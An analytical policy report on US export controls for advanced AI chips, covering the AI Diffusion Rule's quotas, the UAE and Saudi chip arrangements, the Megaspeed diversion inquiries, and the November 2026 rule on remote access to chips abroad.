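India and many Chinese cities subsidise computing through cloud companies so that more people can use it. American export controls are meant to restrict access, keeping the best AI chips from China and other rivals while letting American firms sell to most of the world. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many chips most countries could buy. BIS never enforced those limits. The US government has since made separate arrangements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, under which companies close to the state are among the main recipients of chips.

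### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, shows that the rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, had no national limit. Applications to export chips to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there, were likely to be refused. Roughly 120 countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. They included India, Israel, Poland and the UAE.

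For each country in this middle group, BIS would normally approve export licences until the chips reached a combined 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. This limit covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, and BIS would refuse further applications once it was reached.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A limit of 790 million TPP would therefore have allowed a country about 50,000 H100s, or half as many chips with twice the TPP.

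On the assumptions that Heim and colleagues used, a training run on 50,000 H100s could reach the reporting threshold in the 2023 American order on AI in 108 days. The national limit would therefore have slowed a country that put its whole allowance into one project, but it wouldn't have ruled out a very large training run.

BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* exempted small orders, letting each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, an official notice to exporters, says this is well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. The notice also says the exception does not cover sales through distributors, so BIS excluded these intermediaries from orders it would not review individually.

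Instead of a licence, an exempt order required the buyer to certify that it hadn't already used up its yearly allowance, and the exporter to send BIS a copy of the certification. A parent company and its subsidiaries counted as one buyer. But BIS planned to measure each country's total by adding up licences, so exempt orders wouldn't have counted towards the country's limit. Thirty unrelated buyers could together have imported slightly more in one year than their country's three-year limit.

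### Nobody held the national quota

Importers in each middle-group country applied separately to BIS, which kept a running total against the country's quota. The country's government didn't receive the quota or divide it up. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed for companies in these countries, warned that the rule had started a race among importers for whatever was available.

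Suppose three companies in one country apply in turn for 30,000, 15,000 and 10,000 H100s. BIS approves the first two applications, which leaves room for only 5,000 more chips. The third company can't get its full order, even if it has the best security and the most useful project. First-come, first-served approval rewards companies that apply before they have customers. BIS required a purchase order with each application, but the purchase could be conditional on getting the licence, so applying early would have carried little risk.

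Now suppose the first company secretly sells 10,000 of its chips to a buyer in China. BIS has licensed those chips, so they still take up a fifth of the national limit, and the third company goes without chips because of an offence it had no part in. BIS can punish the first company if it finds out. The national government could have searched the first company's warehouse more easily than any American official, but it had made no promises and had no quota of its own to lose.

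The country limit was a quota that no one held. It worked like a shared fishing ground that the authorities close once the total catch reaches a limit, except that the boats don't know one another's catch. Each importer answered to BIS for its own licence, but nobody answered for the national total. By contrast, European governments distributed their countries' emission allowances themselves, though they gave out too many.

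### What approved companies had to promise

A company could avoid the national limit if BIS approved it in advance as a "validated end user". Its suppliers then didn't need a licence for each shipment. BIS offered two versions of this status for data centres.

Companies with headquarters in the favoured group could apply for universal status, which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in India, more than the entire national quota for the Indian importers who had to share it.

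Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, one country at a time. Their limits rose each quarter until 2027.

| Period | Limit for one company in one country (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

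Chips held by approved companies didn't count towards a country's limit. By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved importers in the same country combined. If the rule had worked as planned, most of the largest data centres would probably have belonged to named companies with explicit duties. The national quota, which belonged to no particular company, would have mattered mainly to smaller buyers.

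The duties were heavy. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the conditions, runs from ties with foreign armies to windows in the server rooms, which it forbids. The main requirements for accountability were these:

- Twice a year, the company had to give BIS a count of its chips, broken down by facility. It also had to account for chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Companies with national status had to list their current customers.
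- It had to tell BIS if it failed to meet any condition, and report thefts or losses in transit within 30 days.
- It had to keep records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and buildings.
- It couldn't pass chips to embargoed countries or train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured group without permission.

An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could prove that its chips hadn't left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly a chip replies to a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres from the server. The test would show that a chip had moved, but not who was renting it.

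Much of the remaining evidence would have come from the company itself, which could falsify it. Under the rule, chips that an approved national user had lost, broken or resold no longer counted towards its limit. This reasonably allowed companies to replace failed hardware, but a dishonest company could sell 1,000 chips to a forbidden buyer, record them as broken, and order 1,000 more. To catch this, an auditor would have to ask for the broken chips, or at least for proof of how the company had disposed of them.

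The rule required an outside assessor to certify each company's security every year. But the assessors had to come from the FedRAMP programme, where companies normally pay their own assessors, so the rule would have had the same weakness that Gujarat's reform removed. BIS could still make its own visits. It could also revoke a company's approval in one country or everywhere, which would have been a large loss for a company that expected to buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

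BIS might have struggled to make enough of those visits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded when the rule came out, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich pointed to the bureau's limited capacity for enforcement. He compared checking data centres without knowing where they all were to looking for a needle in a haystack. Lennart Heim suggested in the same discussion that the rule might reduce the number of licences. Microsoft had previously needed a separate licence for each shipment to the UAE, and one universal approval could replace them, leaving officials more time for the biggest projects. BIS would have had to grant these approvals carefully, because it would no longer see each shipment before it left.

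### How a foreign government could change the limit

A middle-group government could take part in this system only by giving the United States suitable assurances. BIS could then raise its national limit by up to 100%, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the regulation's list of countries that had given these assurances was still blank in July 2025.

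An arrangement between governments mattered even more to a company seeking national status. One passage of the rule made such an arrangement a condition of approval, although another provided only that the United States might seek assurances first. If either government later cancelled the arrangement, BIS could withdraw the company's approval, so a diplomatic dispute could cut off the company's supply of chips even if it had accounted for every chip.

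This made the foreign government a partial guarantor. The government could improve its companies' access to chips by making promises and harm that access by breaking them. But the importers would still have applied to BIS, and the rule didn't require the government to choose among them.

### Repeal before any test

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the new requirements in the meantime and promised a replacement.

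The formal repeal took another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates it to 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed the small-order exemption and the approval scheme for data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the rule also removed the country groups.

The Diffusion Rule is useful evidence about how to design a quota, but it doesn't show how one performs. No country ran out of allowance under it, so nobody knows whether importers would have raced to claim what was left, whether approved companies would have reported honestly, or whether BIS would have been willing to revoke a large company's status.

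One part of the rule stayed in use. It had extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, and BIS kept applying that requirement to places it already considered risky, including much of the Gulf, but ignored it elsewhere.

### The approved list for the UAE

The UAE had been subject to US chip controls since 2023, when American officials extended them to several Middle Eastern countries. In May 2025, the same month that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) added the framework's terms to US regulations.

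This rule lists who in the UAE may receive advanced chips without a licence, but sets no national limit. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an entity-specific approval framework.

| Recipient in the UAE | Position under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Approved, with no end date. State-owned companies, contractors and grantees are not included |
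| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Core42, its cloud business | Approved until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Approved, with no end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Needs a licence, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications |
| Anyone else | Needs a licence, or can ask to join the list |

The US Secretary of Commerce decides who joins, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to do it. The Emirati government has no formal vote but has influence later, because its agencies can divide the chips they receive among themselves and Core42 can choose which customers rent time on its machines. G42 is also close to the state. Its chairman in 2025 was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

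Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises suppliers to check that the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A single unlisted end user brings the whole shipment back under the licence requirement. If a ministry ordered chips to install at a state-owned oil company, for example, the supplier would need a licence, because the ministry's approval doesn't extend to the oil company.

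The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight explain. BIS more likely added this requirement for a technical reason than to put a new restriction on a country it had favoured four months earlier. In July, BIS still relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement to control chips going to unapproved Emirati buyers. Once it repealed that requirement, it needed another one that named the UAE. The rest of the November rule mostly deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

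### Volumes, security and inspection

The July 2026 rule specifies who may receive chips but not how many. The best-known figure comes from Reuters, which reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. If that is right, G42 would receive 300,000 chips over three years. That is close to the 320,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national company by 2027, although newer chips are much more powerful. The 500,000 figure may have changed since the report.

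Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company called Humain. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Because the department had specified each buyer and a maximum amount, the United States could compare that amount with the chips delivered. The department also imposed security and reporting conditions but didn't give their details in its announcement. The July 2026 rule created no approved list for Saudi Arabia, so the Saudi arrangement looks more like ordinary licensing of a favoured company.

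Even less information is public about inspection. According to the July rule, BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. The rule doesn't give that officer a right to enter G42's data centres, and it doesn't require G42 to submit the Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly chip counts. The ordinary restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. Private agreements may contain stricter terms, and the Commerce Department's announcement about G42 and Humain suggests that some do, but the public and other importers haven't seen those terms and so can't judge whether a company meets them.

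BIS expects the changes for the UAE to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, saving only $950 in paperwork. Each application gave an official a reason to ask what the buyer wanted and why, so the information BIS loses may be worth more than the time it saves.

### Should a government answer for the chips?

The Gulf arrangements come closer than the Diffusion Rule to making a government responsible for what happens to chips on its territory. Holding a government responsible in this way applies Bovens's corporate liability to a country. There is a good case for it, because when thirty importers share a country's chips and some go missing, each can blame the others, and American officials may never establish who was at fault. A government that has guaranteed the whole amount can't shift the blame that way.

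A government can also monitor chips within its borders in ways that BIS can't. It has customs officers at the port, it knows which buildings draw enough electricity to run thousands of chips, and its police can search those buildings. In the earlier model, the distant principal caught 30% of misuse and the nearby intermediary caught 60%. A capable government that wanted to find misuse might well catch more than 60%.

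The United States also has diplomatic leverage. The July rule gave approved Emirati recipients easier access to chips and other goods. Government agencies, for example, can now obtain some military goods and equipment for nuclear power without a licence. A government that tolerated smuggling would risk losing this access, a far larger loss than any fine BIS could impose on a trading company in Dubai.

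The threat to withhold chips and other goods deters a government only if it believes the United States would follow through. Suppose a government gains 40 by ignoring a diversion, the United States discovers 30% of such cases, and it could then withhold goods worth 500. If the United States always carries out the threat, the government loses 150 on average and is better off stopping the smuggling. If the government thinks the United States would act only one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 500 = 15, and the government is better off ignoring the diversion. Even doubling the value of the withheld goods would raise the expected loss only to 30, which is still less than the gain of 40.

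One in ten is an invented number, but the July rule suggests that punishment would be difficult. BIS justifies the UAE's new status by citing its help in a recent military operation, its role in countering Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Each of these is also a reason for Washington to avoid a dispute over missing chips. Cutting off supplies to data centres in the UAE would also hurt the American companies building them. FedRAMP faced a smaller version of this problem when it authorised a Microsoft product partly because so many agencies already depended on it.

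A government acting as guarantor can also refuse to cooperate. BIS can demand a company's records and revoke the company's approval if it doesn't provide them, but a foreign ministry can treat the same demand as an insult. The conflict of interest is greatest when the government is the user. The UAE's armed forces may receive chips without a licence, and if they misused the chips, the authorities that BIS relies on for help would be investigating their own colleagues.

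The expiry date for G42 and Core42 partly addresses this. Their approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule seems to be written on the assumption that they will have become US companies by then, though it doesn't define what that means. If they have, American regulators should find it easier to question and penalise them; otherwise, they have to apply again. Either way, Washington can let the supply lapse without taking a hostile step. That makes the threat of a cutoff more believable than a power of revocation that officials would be embarrassed to use, at least until renewal becomes routine. The UAE's government agencies, which would be the hardest recipients to punish, have no such deadline.

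## Renting chips through overseas data centres: Megaspeed and the US rule of November 2026

A company in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and get back a model trained on the chips there. For years, American export controls stopped most Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad, so cloud companies in third countries decided who could use them. Authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia are now investigating one of those cloud companies, Megaspeed. In November 2026, the US government extended its controls to renting.

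### Buying chips and renting them

Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technology change hands. Selling computing time did not count as an export under earlier advice from BIS, which runs the American controls. BIS had advised that the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

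In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the restriction didn't expressly cover computing time that someone else sold to such an entity. Suppose a Chinese company wanted to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. If its Malaysian subsidiary ordered them, the supplier needed a licence. If a Singaporean cloud company ordered them, put them in the same building and rented them all to that subsidiary, the supplier seemed not to need one, even though the Chinese company got the same computing.

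Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review attributes this mainly to Chinese demand for rented computing, though it says some chips probably went on to China as well. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also dropped restrictions on AI models that would have limited such renting.

One advantage of renting for the United States is that the chips stay in a building that inspectors can visit, and the cloud company can cut a customer off, which no one can do to a customer who owns the chips. But the cloud company has to know who the customer is and be willing to act.

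The restriction on sales was never quite complete either. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register set conditions for licensing some chips for China. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS therefore regarded remote access as a risk for chips it allowed into China ten months before it wrote a general rule about chips elsewhere.

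### The Megaspeed chain

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Swiftdata, another Singapore company, owns all of Megaspeed, and the two companies have the same two people as their only listed officers. From 2023 to 2024, Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. The company calls itself an Nvidia cloud partner on its website.

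Nvidia supplied the chips, and Megaspeed bought them. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres, and customers rent computing time on the chips installed there. A Chinese customer could therefore be three steps from Nvidia, or more if it rented through another company.

The best-known figures come from the New York Times. IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* cites the newspaper as reporting that Megaspeed bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia hardware in three years, and that nearly $2 billion of it went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. IBTimes Australia's *Megaspeed International* cites the same newspaper as reporting that Megaspeed used its Malaysian subsidiary to buy nearly $2 billion of chips. These claims differ, because a subsidiary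 can buy chips without installing them in its own country. Megaspeed may have installed the rest of the $5 billion of hardware elsewhere or not yet installed it, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that any is missing.

Investigators and journalists have raised two suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that it rented computing time to Chinese companies, which IBTimes Australia described as legal before the November rule. The other is that some chips physically went to China, which could violate US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has publicly charged it.

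Several organisations were in a position to check part of the chain.

| Organisation | What it could check | What it or Megaspeed has said |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its customer, and the installed chips if it visited | Megaspeed says Nvidia was among those that inspected or reviewed it in 2025 |
| BIS | The chips and compliance with US rules | Megaspeed says BIS also inspected or reviewed it |
| Malaysia's trade ministry | Chips in Malaysia and, since July 2025, permits for chips leaving | Megaspeed says the ministry did too; the ministry says it never cleared Speedmatrix |
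| Singapore's authorities | Declarations of where servers were going | They suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere |
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Who rents the chips | Megaspeed says its business is lawful |
| A US law firm hired by Megaspeed | The number of chips and compliance with US rules | Megaspeed announced the review in November 2026 |

In a statement of 23 December 2025, Megaspeed said that several institutions had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers or other illegal activity. The Business Times asked the Malaysian ministry whether it had made such checks, which buildings they covered and what they found, but had no answer when it published *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026). A few days later the ministry said that Speedmatrix "has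 never been cleared" of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

Both statements could be true, because an inspector can find nothing wrong on one visit even if a company has broken the rules. The New York Times, citing trade records, counted more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. The inspections Megaspeed described came mostly or entirely after those shipments. Inspectors could have counted the chips in the building, but to learn whether any had already left, they would have needed to compare that count with the purchase records.

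The new inventory could settle this if the law firm has access to every site and publishes what it finds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Megaspeed hasn't disclosed how many chips it owns, what BIS examined or whether any authority identified a violation. Megaspeed is also paying for the review, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. Even a perfect count would address only the suspicion that chips left. Someone would have to go through the customer records to find out who rented the chips.

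### Three governments ask different questions

The US government has been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, according to the New York Times, and Bloomberg has reported that the Justice Department is investigating. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the government has also wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list. If so, officials were considering a penalty for this one company as well as a general rule.

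Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", and confirmed on 30 October 2026 that the investigation was continuing. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. In a separate case, prosecutors have charged two companies over 917 servers bought in 41 transactions, alleging that the companies had reason to believe the servers were connected with a supplier's criminal activity. The Megaspeed inquiry similarly concerns whether exporters told Singapore the truth about where servers were going.

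Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that the country had not begun an investigation and had seen no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Three days later his ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips. Tom's Hardware refers to "months of investigating", which is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement unless it means earlier, informal checks. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country.

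Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American chips only since July 2025, just after the period covered by the reported shipments. A company exporting chips in early 2025 didn't need that permit, though lying to customs would still have been an offence. Speedmatrix needs no permit to import chips. Neither Asian inquiry, as announced, concerns who rented the chips, so both could end without findings and without resolving the American question about remote customers.

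Sources also disagree about when a former senior executive left Megaspeed. Reuters, citing other media, reports that she finished an eight-month term as managing director in November 2023. According to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*, Megaspeed says she left an executive post in August 2025. She may have held more than one post. The time between the two dates covers most of the period in which Megaspeed grew, so a supplier trying to establish who ran the company would have needed to resolve the discrepancy.

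### The Treasury blames Commerce

American officials have argued in public about who should have acted sooner. According to Ekonomist, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for not supervising exports of Nvidia's advanced chips closely enough. BIS then announced the new rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the government's new term for AI. The release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

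Who deserves Bessent's criticism depends on facts the investigations have not yet established. If chips left Malaysia for China, BIS may have failed to enforce an existing rule. If Megaspeed only rented out computing time, enforcement officers had little to enforce, because BIS's guidance treated that service as outside its regulations. The fault would then lie with whoever left the guidance in place, which might include the White House as well as Commerce.

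The new rule could make the next dispute over who is responsible harder to settle, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. If Chinese companies keep renting large numbers of chips, the Treasury can blame Commerce for poor enforcement, and Commerce can reply that the rule was badly drafted.

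### What the new rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS dates its announcement 15 November, while most law firms give the 16th. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must already obey it, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or another of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can need a licence without being certain. BIS decides each application on its merits.

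The rule also covers indirect access. If a Thai company rents chips and passes the computing time to a Chinese company, the data centre is still providing it "to or for" the Chinese company. Katten adds that the rule covers customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them, although those companies may never log in to the data centre.

A data centre's customers can change after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Jakarta buys 2,000 H100s to serve Indonesian banks, loses their business a year later and offers to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator needs a licence before it can do so, even though no chips move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Anyone who ships chips without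 a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media. The exception requires a filing with BIS and doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Because the same chips can run either kind of system, a data centre relying on the exception would have to know what its customer runs, which cloud companies normally can't see.

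### Counting to 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre passes the threshold with 758 of them. It needs only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, or four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells a similar chip. The small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

It is also far below what the largest models need. Under the assumptions Heim and colleagues used for the 2023 American order on AI, 757 H100s would take well over ten years to reach the order's reporting threshold for a training run. BIS has therefore left Chinese companies room to rent chips for small projects but little room to rent enough for the most advanced projects, at least from any single data centre.

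Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two companies with the same Chinese parent. Each company has access to about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. The data centre is over the threshold only if it has to add the two together.

The published wording is unclear on this point. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country, which suggests a separate count for each company. But lawyers' summaries of the operative section refer to access for "companies", which suggests one total for all restricted customers. On the second reading, the data centre would need a licence even if the two companies had different parents. A company's parent determines whether it is restricted, but it isn't clear whether the parent also determines whose chips a data centre must add together.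 Morrison Foerster identifies the method of aggregation as a key issue for comments to BIS. Until BIS explains, a cautious operator would add up the computing power used by all its restricted customers.

The rule is more explicit about when to count data centres together. "Linked data centres" count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. If a cloud company provides 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta to the same Chinese customer, each site has 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. The company needs a licence if it runs the sites as one system, but apparently not if they are separate, even though the customer has the same number of chips.

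The threshold also applies to each supplier of computing rather than to each customer's total, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected cloud companies without any of them passing 12 million. The three might not know about each other's rentals. BIS would need records from all three to add up the rentals, but companies below the threshold don't have to apply for a licence.

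### Checking a customer's customer

Before the rule, a chip supplier was often safest asking a data centre little about its customers. Bac and Kucuksenel's model covers a supervisor that somebody pays in advance not to look, and the supplier had a similar reward in the sale. BIS has tried to make ignorance risky by requiring a supplier that wants to show it didn't know of a restricted use to obtain, and be able to provide, information about the data centre's checks on its own customers. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers.

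If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, this "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", according to the rule's text as quoted in National Law Review. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, but because the knowledge is only presumed, it could do so with other evidence, such as the customer's ownership records.

The presumption will work better when the data centre wants more chips. Suppose a data centre earns 10 a year from a customer it would rather not identify, and expects to earn 50 a year from chips it has on order. If it refuses to name the customer, it may lose the order and give up 50 to keep 10, so it will probably answer. Once it has all the chips it needs, it has little to lose by refusing its supplier. It would still need a licence for a restricted customer, but BIS would have to discover the customer some other way.

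The presumption also doesn't help much against a false answer. The supplier gets its information about the customers from the data centre, which relies on what they say about themselves. Each earns money from the party it checks, as auditors did under Gujarat's old rules, so the supplier wants the sale to go ahead and the data centre wants to keep the rent. No independent body repeats a random sample of the checks, though BIS could investigate a suspicious case.

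Checking a customer's customers is harder still. Suppose a software firm in Singapore, owned by Singaporeans, rents 1,000 H100s and uses them to train models for a dozen clients. The firm passes an ownership check. But if a client in Shenzhen uses 800 of the chips, the data centre is indirectly providing that company with 12.7 million TPP and may need a licence. With 400 chips, the total would be well below the threshold. To tell these cases apart, the data centre needs its customer's client list and some measure of how much each client uses.

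Many data centres have no right to ask customers who their clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protection they now need. New contracts can require customers to disclose their clients, but the operator will have trouble verifying the list without seeing the code or data. The software firm also has an innocent reason to resist disclosure, since the data centre might compete for the same clients.

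### Licences for five countries

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. The US Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials.

Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as BIS gets a monthly report on the shipments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A report on chips shipped in March is due by the first business day of April. Katten's summary puts the duty to report on the recipient, but Morrison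 Foerster puts it on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, BIS would get information from someone other than the exempt company.

The exemption applies only to the five-country licence. If an American cloud company in Malaysia rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the data-centre rule still applies. The monthly reports would help BIS trace the chips, but they record shipments, not rentals, so they wouldn't reveal the Chinese customer unless the exporter named it as an end user.

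For everyone else, BIS's licence decision depends partly on how effective the importing country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A careful Singaporean importer could therefore have a harder time getting a licence because Singapore doesn't enforce foreign export controls. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. This is a weaker form of the government guarantee in the Gulf agreements. The governments of these five countries made no promise to the United States, but their companies may find it harder to import chips if the governments don't help.

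### Who is liable, and what remains hidden

If someone built a chain like Megaspeed's today, the chip supplier would have to ask about the data centre's customers, and the company operating the chips would need a licence to serve large Chinese ones. This is an improvement, because each company could previously say it was not responsible for the next one's customers. But the duties fall on the companies that supply and operate the chips, while the Chinese customer benefits most from a false answer. BIS can do little to that customer beyond denying it things it already can't buy.

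It may also be unclear which company counts as the operator. Speedmatrix is a tenant in data centres, so a landlord provides the building and electricity while Speedmatrix controls the chips. BIS requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to seek a licence after a change of use. Speedmatrix seems the natural applicant, since it would sign the rental contract and the landlord might never learn the customer's name. But unless BIS specifies who must apply, each company could claim to have relied on the other to do so.

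Penalties may also be difficult to collect. Megaspeed has $3 billion in assets, but if lenders or suppliers have claims on most of the hardware, much less would be available to pay a fine. An intermediary with little money of its own is hard to deter, as the earlier model showed. The most useful threat is probably to cut off its future supply of chips, but this works only while the intermediary hopes to grow.

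BIS also sees little of what happens to chips between transactions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made approved data-centre companies count their chips twice a year, but the new rule ends that scheme. For example, an exporter could accurately report that 2,000 chips went to Johor in March, but BIS could not tell from that report whether 500 of them left in June.

Malaysia may fill part of this gap. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Based on an estimate by Sastry and colleagues, 10,000 H100s should draw about 12.5 megawatts when busy, before cooling. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips but draws 3 megawatts for months, most of the chips are either idle or elsewhere. Officials would have to visit to find out which, but the disclosures would help them decide which data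 centres to inspect first.

The rule doesn't cover computing time rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. As far as this rule goes, a Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence. American authorities can at least inspect a data centre there and demand its records directly. Still, it is odd that a rule about who uses the chips depends so heavily on where they are.

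### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale argues that BIS seems to be claiming a power that Congress didn't clearly give it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, but the new rule in effect regulates a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but BIS issued its rule without waiting for it to become law.

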